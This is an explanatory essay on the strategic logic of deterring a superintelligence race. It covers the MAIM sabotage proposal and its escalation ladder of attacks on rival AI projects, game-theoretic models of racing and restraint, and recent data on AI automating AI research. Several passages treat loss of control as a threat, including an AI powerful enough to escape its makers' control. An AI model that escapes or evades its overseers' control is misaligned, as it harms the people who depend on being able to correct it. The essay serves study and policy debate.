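# Deterring a race to superintelligence: the strategic logic and the assumptions that could reverse it

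## What is a superintelligence race, and what would it mean to deter one?

A superintelligence race is a competition between states to build superintelligence (ASI) first, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all strategically important cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Deterring the race means convincing a state's leaders not to try to build ASI alone, because they expect that the attempt would fail or leave the state worse off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for doing this, in which rivals threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

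States compete over technology all the time, but the belief that coming first matters enormously makes this competition a race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser term for AI roughly as capable as people) would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Donald Trump's version is "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kluth, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*).

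"Winning" is a slightly misleading word, because the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A lead of a week would not let a state rule the world, and a country whose AI stays nearly as good as the other side's is unlikely to lose its independence. The two parties that matter are the leader, the state ahead in AI development, and the rival, a state that fears the consequences of that lead. Most writers cast the United States as leader and China as rival. Delaney notes that the roles could swap, and that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, since it has little hope of competing. He also concedes that treating the United States as one decision-maker is a simplification, because private companies make many of the key decisions there.

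A small gap could become a large one if AI systems designed their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion". They imagine running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if bottlenecks held the overall speed-up to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A leader that started this process a few months before its rivals might end up years ahead. It might also lose control of what it was building, and the argument for sabotage relies heavily on that possibility.

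### Denial, punishment and prevention

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army, distinguishes deterring someone, which means discouraging them from acting, from compelling them, which means forcing them into a course of action. A state that tells a rival not to hand its AI research over to machines is trying to deter it, while a state that tells a rival to shut down a project already under way is trying to compel it. The second demand is harder to obey because the rival government has to back down publicly. In a race that has already begun, states may end up making that demand.

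The usual definition of deterrence, given by the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke in 1974, is persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Glenn Snyder had already distinguished two kinds, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) recounts. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as when a shopkeeper bolts the till to the counter. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond the failure of the action, as when a shopkeeper prosecutes every thief.

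Some classic theorists thought denial more persuasive than punishment, and Mazarr and colleagues explain why. An attacker can see the troops in its way, but it has to guess whether the other side intends to punish it. Carrying out a punishment also risks further escalation, while troops already in place show the defender's resolve before anyone fires.

A threat to sabotage an AI project is mainly a threat of denial, because it is a threat to make the project fail. Denial usually takes place on the defender's own territory and looks much like ordinary defence, whereas sabotage requires the rival to break something in the leader's territory. The rival would often use hidden cyber tools that the leader cannot inspect and that may stop working once it can. Most of the advantages that theorists saw in denial came from its being visible and defensive, so they do not automatically apply to sabotage.

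Sabotage of this kind is also a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An attack that forestalls an imminent assault is usually called preemptive. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, uses "preemption" for the sabotage it proposes, on the grounds that a state would see a rival's sole possession of ASI as an imminent threat to its existence. It also suggests that pursuing dominance through ASI could itself count as an act of war. That is contestable. A data centre full of research software is a less immediate threat than an army massing on a border, because the harm the rival fears depends on what the leader later chooses to do or fails to control. "Preventive" is therefore more accurate, and the original 2025 paper uses that word.

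### A threat in two moves

Game theory studies how the choices of rational players combine to produce outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that these can include outcomes none of the players intended. The central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its choice alone, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

Suppose the leader moves first and either holds back or races. If it races, the rival either accepts this or sabotages the project. Each outcome has a score for each side, with zero representing the status quo. The scores are invented, and sabotage always works in this example.

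| Outcome | Leader's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Leader races, rival accepts | +10 | −10 |
| Leader races, rival sabotages | −5 | −6 |

The rival's −6 covers the cost of the operation and the risk that the leader hits back. We can solve the game by backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as finding the best choice at the last move, taking it as given, and working back towards the first. At the last move, the rival sabotages because −6 is better than −10. The leader foresees this and holds back because 0 is better than −5. The threat deters the leader without the rival having to carry it out.

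Now suppose sabotage is more dangerous, so that the rival's payoff from it is −12 instead of −6. If the leader races, the rival will accept the race, because its payoff from doing so is −10. The leader foresees this, so it races even if the rival threatens to attack.

Even with sabotage at −12, "the leader holds back and the rival plans to sabotage" is an equilibrium. A leader that believes the plan would only lose by racing, and the rival loses nothing by keeping a plan that nobody tests. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because it depends on a bluff. *Extensive-Form Games*, a textbook chapter on games played in sequence, presents removing such empty threats as the main reason to use the method. Under backward induction, a threat deters only if carrying it out would be worthwhile when the time comes. Real governments do sometimes believe bluffs, but a policy for preventing a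 war or an AI catastrophe should not depend on that.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a paper describing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which the threat of sabotage by others deters any state's bid for AI dominance. They call the sabotage a "maiming attack", a term that covers everything from covert tampering to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

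Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the rival is in danger whether or not the leader keeps control of a very powerful AI. If the leader keeps control, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that cancel out the rival's nuclear deterrent, leaving the rival at its mercy. If the leader loses control, the AI endangers everyone. They think loss of control is highly likely if anyone runs an automated research loop at full speed. Because both outcomes threaten its survival, the rival has a reason to act before the project is finished, even if it doesn't know which one to expect.

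The two halves of the argument give the rival different motives. A rival that fears domination wants to prevent the leader from being the only one with ASI and would be content to build its own, while one that fears loss of control should want nobody, itself included, to build it in a hurry. The argument also leaves out the case in which the leader keeps control of an AI that is very capable but not powerful enough to dominate rivals. The paper does include something like this case in a diagram of possible outcomes, where an American project pulls ahead without producing a superweapon and Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

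The rival's options form an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses ordered by severity. The paper's example has five rungs.

| Rung | What the rival does | How openly |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' messages, devices and buildings | In secret |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), quietly degrades training, makes chips fail more often | In secret; the damage may pass for an ordinary fault |
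| Overt cyberattack | Attacks data centres or the power plants that feed them, deletes code | Visibly |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants | Openly, with weapons |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once, threatens targets unrelated to AI | Openly, and close to war |

The authors expect states to rely mostly on the lower rungs and think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary". Training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so a developer might not recognize a disappointing result as an attack. Their model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. At the top of the ladder, the threat shifts from denial to punishment, because states would bomb or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

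Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not protect itself at a tolerable cost. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundreds of billions. A rival could also strike during construction, and a bribed insider or a hacker could still get into the finished site. They therefore conclude that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, without requiring a treaty.

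They do not expect it to remain stable on its own, however, so they propose several measures. States should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They should build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack kills fewer people. They should improve their cyber weapons, so that they have an option between doing nothing and launching missiles. And they should keep AI chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, whom threats may not deter.

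The measure that seems oddest at first is an agreement between states not to harden their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to attack by the other. If the leading state fortifies its project, its rival loses the milder ways of stopping it and is left with the violent ones. Even rumours of fortification could push a nervous rival into attacking early. The advice on information security follows the same reasoning. It recommends enough protection to stop well-financed terrorists, but does not extend to the level needed to stop the most capable states. Frelinger and Mueller take roughly the opposite view and want to reduce the risk of conflict by making the AI sector more resilient.

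Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. Human inspectors might learn trade secrets, so one proposal is for AI systems to examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is keeping to declared limits. Later, states might agree on limits to development and on jointly operated off-switches. The standoff is meant to be temporary. The hope is that it ends with several states supervising a slow automated research loop and negotiating how to divide the benefits.

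MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the form of nuclear deterrence in which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a rival's project before anyone has attacked.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Readers of the proposal have often argued about different things, because it contains two claims. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten or carry out sabotage, so no state will build ASI alone. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition and make it more stable, because it is the safest available path. Delaney, who separates the two most clearly, breaks the descriptive claim into three steps and gives it about a 25 per cent chance of coming true. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly distinguish their "core observations" from their proposals, and the original paper denies advocating attacks on anyone's AI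 facilities.

Someone can hold either claim without the other. A person might expect sabotage, think it disastrous, and conclude that the leader should reassure its rivals or fortify its data centres. Someone else might expect governments not to react to the race, and wish they were more alarmed. One of Delaney's suggestions for people who prefer MAIM to an American race is to raise China's concern about the risks, which would make little sense if the descriptive claim were already well established.

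Objections also divide into those against the prediction and those against the recommendation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critical essay, disputes the prediction by arguing that the threat "just isn't credible", and the recommendation by arguing that the doctrine would be "profoundly destabilizing". Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the second objection that much of the danger comes from racing towards ASI and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. That reply is fair, but it does not show that the stabilising measures would work, and a declared policy of sabotage can still make a bad situation worse.

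### Crucial considerations and flip points

Some disagreements about MAIM would only adjust the advice a government ought to follow, while others would reverse it. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument that would "overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct our efforts. His example is a hiker who is fussing over how much water to carry and the exact bearing to follow, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes the fine-tuning worthless. Bostrom adds that such considerations can come in series, each reversing the one before, and that a person may stop thinking before the series ends.

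When a quantity is uncertain, it helps to find the flip point, the value at which the best choice changes. For example, if getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day, the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. A change in the forecast from 40 to 80 per cent doesn't affect the decision, but a change from 18 to 22 per cent reverses it. If the forecast turns out to be for another town, it is an unreliable guide to whether to carry the umbrella.

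The leader's best move in the two-move game also changes at a threshold. The rival loses 10 by accepting the leader's race, so it should sabotage the race if it would lose less than 10 by doing so. With everything else unchanged, the leader should hold back if the rival would lose 9 from sabotage and race if it would lose 11. That loss depends partly on the rival's guess at how likely its attack is to start a war, which no intelligence service can measure to within ten per cent.

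## Why would two states race when both fear disaster?

Two governments can race to superintelligence even if each believes the race might end in catastrophe and would prefer that nobody race. Neither controls what the other does, and a state that holds back alone could end up at the mercy of the one that didn't. For now, we assume that neither side can sabotage the other's projects, so each decides only whether to race or hold back.

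### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies this model to AI with the scores below. The leader's score comes first in each pair.

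| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the leader gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the leader gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the leader either way. The same is true for the rival, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. An agreement to hold back wouldn't help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

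Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, and this table shows how they think its supporters see the world. Those supporters expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could mount serious resistance. They prefer gaining that advantage to shared restraint, and they think a race between both sides is bad but better than being left behind.

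The paper then changes three scores, one at a time. It lowers the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. It lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first might not bring dominance. It raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperating states would have more time and could work on safety together. The result is a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing.

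| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Leader races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the best choice for each side is to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on trust. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taken at face value, they imply that the leader should hold back if it thinks the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in three. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 5, the chance would have to be above one in two. If it were worth 3, a leader certain of the rival's restraint would be indifferent between holding back and racing.

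The first of the three changes would not stop a race on its own, because even if a mutual race is worth 1 instead of 2, each state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Persuading governments that a race is more dangerous than they thought therefore may not change their behaviour. They would have to come to prefer shared restraint to winning alone, or to see a mutual race as worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the second possibility in a footnote, noting that human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. A government that believed this, and believed that joining the race would add to the risk of extinction, would rather lose than join.

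### The RAND model

The scores in those tables are assumptions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive them from a few more basic quantities in the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a "baseline" pace of development and an "accelerated" one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get A. The other gets B, a positive amount it earns by adopting what the first has built.

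If both states choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower state still gets there first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both face an expected harm c when AGI arrives, from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Suppose the rival sticks to the baseline. By accelerating, the leader raises its chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. It also brings the cost c on itself. Restraint is therefore stable when

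(½ − x)(A − B) < c.

If the left side is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is ¼. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth an extra 80, so the gain is 20, which is also the flip point for c.

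| What the countries do | Scores if c = 10 | Scores if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70 instead of 60, so restraint fails. When c is 30, it gets 50 instead of 60, so restraint can last. The value of second place, B, also matters. Abraham and colleagues require B to be positive, but a country that expected the winner to dominate it might put B at −100. The gain from accelerating, before subtracting c, would then be 50, so a cost of 30 would no longer be enough to restrain the two countries.

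If the rival is already accelerating, however, both countries suffer c whatever the leader does, so the leader's choice depends only on its chances of winning. It gains 20 by joining in, whether c is 10 or 10,000. A mutual race is therefore always an equilibrium in this model. Restraint is "stable" in the sense that it can last once both sides expect it, but this doesn't mean it will happen.

That result assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work might change. If the second racer raised c by more than 20, a country whose rival was racing would do better to stay out.

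They also assume that both governments agree about the size of the danger, but one government underestimating it is enough to start a race. If the leader puts c at 30 and the rival puts it at 10, the rival will accelerate whatever the leader does. If the leader realizes this, it will accelerate too, although it would have kept to an agreement with a rival that shared its fears.

### Choosing again and again

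Governments can revise their AI policies every year, and repeated choices sometimes make cooperation possible. If both sides know which round of a prisoner's dilemma will be the last, both will defect in that round whatever happened earlier and, by backward induction, in every round before it. If neither side knows when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation, provided both care enough about the future.

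AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, each round passes without AGI with probability p. In those rounds the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country picks a pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

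[(1 − p)/p] × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

When AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round, p is close to 1 and the left side shrinks towards zero, so the decision depends mostly on which pace brings the higher payoff before AGI arrives. That could make restraint harder, because a country that accelerates alone may well earn more from its AI industry. If F exceeds C by 2 and each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, the cost needed to deter the countries in the earlier example rises from 20 to 38.

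Restraint does better when each country can react to what the other has done. Under a "grim trigger", both start at the baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Rearranged, the condition for restraint is

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(½ − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by cheating, and the right side is what it gains before the punishment starts. The earlier case where c is 10 was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. Suppose that in this case C is 3, D is 2 and F is 5. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, a country that cheats loses 19 and gains 4.7, so restraint holds. With a 50 per cent chance, it loses 11 and gains 11.5, so restraint fails. Restraint begins to fail at a chance of about 48 per cent.

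A round here is the time one country takes to notice that the other has accelerated and to respond. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer or if cheating is hard to detect. An automated AI research loop could be especially damaging to cooperation, because the race might be over before the other side noticed that it had begun.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that waiting does not protect a state when a rival's mistake would ruin it as surely as its own. This differs from ordinary investment, where economists usually expect uncertainty to make investors wait so they can learn more before committing.

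A simplified version of his model leaves out the cost of development. The first state to deploy gets V with probability 1 − r and suffers ruin, worth −D, with probability r. The other state gets nothing if all goes well and suffers the same ruin if it doesn't. In this example, V is 100, D is 1,000 and r is 0.2.

- Moving first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.
- Moving second is worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

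If each state is sure that one of them will deploy, each rushes to be first, although both would prefer the score of 0 they would get if nobody deployed. Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the scores to −1,920 for moving first and −2,000 for letting the other state move first. Moving first is still better by 80, because the loss from catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys first.

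In Tan's full model, the value of the technology changes over time, longer safety research makes the AI more likely to be safe, and the second mover may receive a share of the prize. Tan compares the threshold above which going first is better than going second with the threshold above which deploying has a positive expected value. A larger catastrophe raises only the second threshold, which widens the gap between them. Tan calls this gap the "suicide region" because states in it rush to deploy even though they expect deployment to leave them worse off. In the simplified version, any prize makes going first better than going second, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 250 when D is 1,000, or 2,500 when D is 10,000.

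Tan concludes that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would by itself only raise governments' estimate of D, and would not slow the race unless it led them to change the payoffs.

### Two ways to break the cancellation

The cancellation requires the risk to be the same whoever goes first. Suppose that moving first carries a 0.3 risk of ruin, while letting the rival go first carries a risk of 0.2. Moving first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, which is worse than the −200 from waiting. Waiting becomes better once the risk from moving first exceeds about 0.27, so roughly seven extra percentage points of risk outweigh the whole prize. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal once the two risks differ. If D were 10,000 instead of 1,000, less than one extra percentage point would be enough to make waiting better.

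A rival might be more likely to build superintelligence safely, because its engineers are better at safety or because it would test for longer if nobody were chasing it. But each government is more likely to believe that it is the safer one. If the leader thinks its own risk is 0.1 and the rival's is 0.2, moving first is worth −10 and waiting is still worth −200. Tan calls the extra incentive to move first a "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference in risk, so the governments most afraid of catastrophe feel it most strongly. Both governments can feel it at once, although they can't both be the safer one. Tan sees the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies who have justified joining the race by citing their competitors' lower standards.

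The second assumption is that somebody will certainly deploy. The calculation changes if the rival might never deploy when the leader waits. With equal risks of 0.2, moving first is still worth −120, but waiting is worth −200 multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. The leader should therefore wait if it puts that chance below 60 per cent, or below 96 per cent if D is 10,000. A worse catastrophe does favour restraint here, because waiting might avoid it altogether.

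### A choice before the race and a choice inside it

The RAND report and Tan's paper seem to contradict each other. In the first, a large enough shared danger makes restraint stable, while in the second, the size of the danger makes no difference. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas he models countries already in one, each assuming the other will accelerate.

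The algebra supports him, and the two models are more similar than they look. In the RAND model, too, the danger no longer affects the decision once the rival accelerates. In the simplified version of Tan's model, a state certain that its rival will wait should also wait, because 0 is better than −120. Both models therefore contain a stag hunt, but they differ in what each player expects the other to do. The RAND result assumes that each country expects restraint from the other and that there is a slower route to AGI that avoids the extra danger. Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy regardless and that its deployment carries the same chance of ruin.

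His conclusion about warning shots therefore looks too strong. A disaster that publicly frightened both governments could make each less certain that the other would keep racing. If that probability fell from 70 to 50 per cent, it would cross the 60 per cent flip point even with D unchanged. It is hard to say whether a disaster would have this effect, because it could also convince each side that the other was the reckless one.

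Tan's contrast with nuclear war depends on the same assumption. If a first strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and a 20 per cent chance of bringing devastating retaliation, attacking is worth −120 with the earlier numbers. Waiting keeps the peace and is worth 0, so the state doesn't attack, and the worse the war would be, the larger the prize would have to be to justify attacking. In the AI race, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's catastrophe. That difference is real, but Tan is comparing a nuclear power that trusts its enemy not to strike with an AI power that is sure its rival will deploy. A nuclear power that expected an imminent attack wouldn't get 0 from waiting either.

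### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan offers two remedies that change the payoffs. The first, private liability, penalizes only the state that deploys an unsafe AI and not the second mover, so the penalty can't cancel out. He calculates that the penalty should be twice D, since each state ignores the ruin it would bring on the other. In the simplified example, a penalty of 2,000 in the event of ruin would make going first attractive only if the prize were above 500, the point at which the two states together would break even.

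Nobody could collect such a penalty after an extinction, so Tan would have developers post collateral in advance and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. He admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but his scheme may not require that much. In his equations the state pays only if the AI proves unsafe, whereas under the collateral scheme it pays for any uncertified deployment. Because that loss is certain, it can be smaller. In the example, losing 400 for certain would have the same effect as a penalty of 2,000 paid only if the AI proves unsafe. Finding somebody to hold the money is harder. A government can demand collateral from a company, but no higher authority can demand it from the United States or China. Tan also accepts that a state might consider dominance worth the lost collateral.

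His second remedy is to share the prize. If the first mover had to hand over half of V, both states would score −160 in the example and neither would gain by rushing. In his full model, the share needed is slightly below half and rises with the size of the catastrophe. Sharing the prize directly addresses the fear of losing, which liability leaves in place. But the winner could break its promise to share once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else.

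### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument for racing from four premises: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors lack it will have a decisive strategic advantage; national security depends on who gains that advantage; and some other state is racing or is likely to. Anyone who accepts all four will find unilateral restraint hard to defend, because a state that holds back gives up that advantage and still faces most of the danger.

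The case for racing is stronger if losing is itself a calamity. In the simplified version of Tan's model, the second mover scores 0 when the AI is safe, as if living under a dominant rival were no worse than the status quo. If that outcome is worth −100 instead, waiting is worth −280 when the rival deploys, and the leader should wait only if it thinks the chance of the rival deploying is below about 43 per cent. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that believed this literally would consider domination at least as bad as ruin, and would wait only if the chance were below 12 per cent.

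Supporters of racing also argue that it could make AI safer. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them, and those systems could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses at length. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" so that it could use part of it for safety work when the most dangerous stage arrived, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country two years ahead can stop for a year and still win, which is impossible with a lead of two weeks.

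This is the best argument for racing, because it doesn't require anyone to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. But it requires the leader to slow down just when it is closest to superintelligence, and the fear that justified building the lead is also a reason not to give it up. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes China will not attack before the United States finishes, and that Washington will make safety a priority. They see little sign that safety is a priority under the Trump administration.

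### Is a race for dominance self-defeating?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap: Why a Race to Artificial Superintelligence Is Self-Defeating* (2024) that the premises of the case for racing also count against it, because the dangers of a race grow with the power superintelligence would give its owner. If that power would let the owner dominate everyone else, other states have a reason to go to war before the project is finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat rival states could also escape the control of its makers. If they did keep control, whoever commanded it could use it against their own country's institutions.

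The argument is strongest against people who expect the largest advantage from winning. Someone who expects a modest advantage has less to fear on all three counts, but also has less reason to race. The argument doesn't show that losing would be tolerable. If the rival wins, control could still be lost, and any domination would come from abroad. Katzke and Futerman therefore give the leading state a reason to prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the leading state still has to worry about what its rival will do.

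Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the claim that racing helps safety research. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Faster progress brings better tools for safety work sooner, but also the systems that need controlling. Even a technical solution to controlling AI would do little to prevent a war or stop a dictator from misusing AI. Laws and agreements against those dangers take time to negotiate, however capable the machines become.

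They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain its opponent would race no matter what, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models available for anyone to download, none of which they would expect in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues (2026) find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were racing.

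This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. But a rival's intentions depend partly on what the leader does. If Beijing sees the United States accelerate, it has less reason to expect restraint in return. In the stag hunt above, restraint makes sense for each side only if it puts the chance of the other's restraint above one in three. An American decision to race as a precaution could push China's estimate below that figure and lead China to race too.

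## Would reaching superintelligence first let one state dominate the others?

The case for sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project, and much of the case for racing, assumes that the first state to succeed could dominate all the others. A state that would merely end up second best has little reason to sabotage the leader. The assumption could be wrong because the leader might never get far enough ahead, or because even a very large lead in AI might not let it defeat a country with nuclear weapons.

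### How a short lead becomes a long one

Suppose the leader is four months ahead. At today's pace, that lead amounts to roughly one new model. Now suppose the leader automates its research and advances ten times as fast. Four months later, it has made what would be forty months of progress at today's pace, while the rival has only reached the point where the leader started.

This depends on what the rival does in the meantime. If the leader starts 4 months ahead and moves at a times today's pace while the rival moves at b times, the gap after t months is 4 + (a − b)t months of progress at today's pace.

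| What happens | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 4 | 4 |
| Leader speeds up tenfold, rival never does | 40 | 112 |
| Leader speeds up tenfold, rival does the same four months later | 40 | 40 |
| Leader speeds up tenfold, rival fivefold at the same time | 24 | 64 |
| Both speed up tenfold at once | 4 | 4 |

We should expect the third row if the rival is following the same path four months behind. The gap grows to forty months of progress and stops growing when the rival's own automated research loop starts. It shrinks again if the leader runs into diminishing returns. If the leader fell back to today's pace while the rival was still moving at ten times that pace, the gap would shrink to four months of progress within four months.

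So a sudden lead may be temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do before the rival catches up. Delaney suggests that the leader could interfere with the rival's AI projects while building its own economic and then military strength. The case in the third row would then become the one in the second.

### Too slow to frighten, too fast to stop

The faster the leader's AI improves, the more reason a rival has to intervene, but only up to a point. Delaney notes that if takeoff (the period in which AI improves very rapidly) is too fast, it may catch China off guard, and if it is too slow, the United States may not gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably leave China time to respond.

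In an example with invented numbers, dominance takes a gap of sixty months of progress, the rival starts four months behind, and it needs two months to notice the leader's loop and sabotage it. Because the rival starts its own loop after four months, the gap peaks at four months multiplied by the leader's speed-up.

- If the leader speeds up less than fifteenfold, the gap never reaches sixty. A rival that understood this would have no reason to attack.
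- At twentyfold, the gap reaches sixty after about three months, so the rival has both a motive and enough time.
- At fortyfold, it reaches sixty after about six weeks, before the rival can act.

The upper limit is a speed-up of 29, so sabotage is both worthwhile and feasible only between 15 and 29. If the leader started eight months ahead instead of four, the range would run from 7.5 to 27, so the threat of sabotage can work over a wider range when the lead is larger.

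The range disappears if the rival takes more than four months to react, the length of the leader's head start, whatever gap dominance requires. After four months the rival has its own loop and the gap has stopped growing, so if the leader hasn't won by then, it won't. Sabotage can therefore work in this model only if the rival can respond in less time than the leader's head start. The rival could gain time by acting on a forecast before the loop begins, but its evidence would be weaker, and even a loop already under way may be hard to detect.

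### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. Its scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached that level in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work was at level 5.

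That is a steep rise, but the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's August risk report addresses speed more directly. Anthropic believes that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Even at double speed, a four-month head start would amount to only eight months of progress at the normal pace.

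OpenAI's figures are also impressive and hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and computing power will limit how many ideas they can test.

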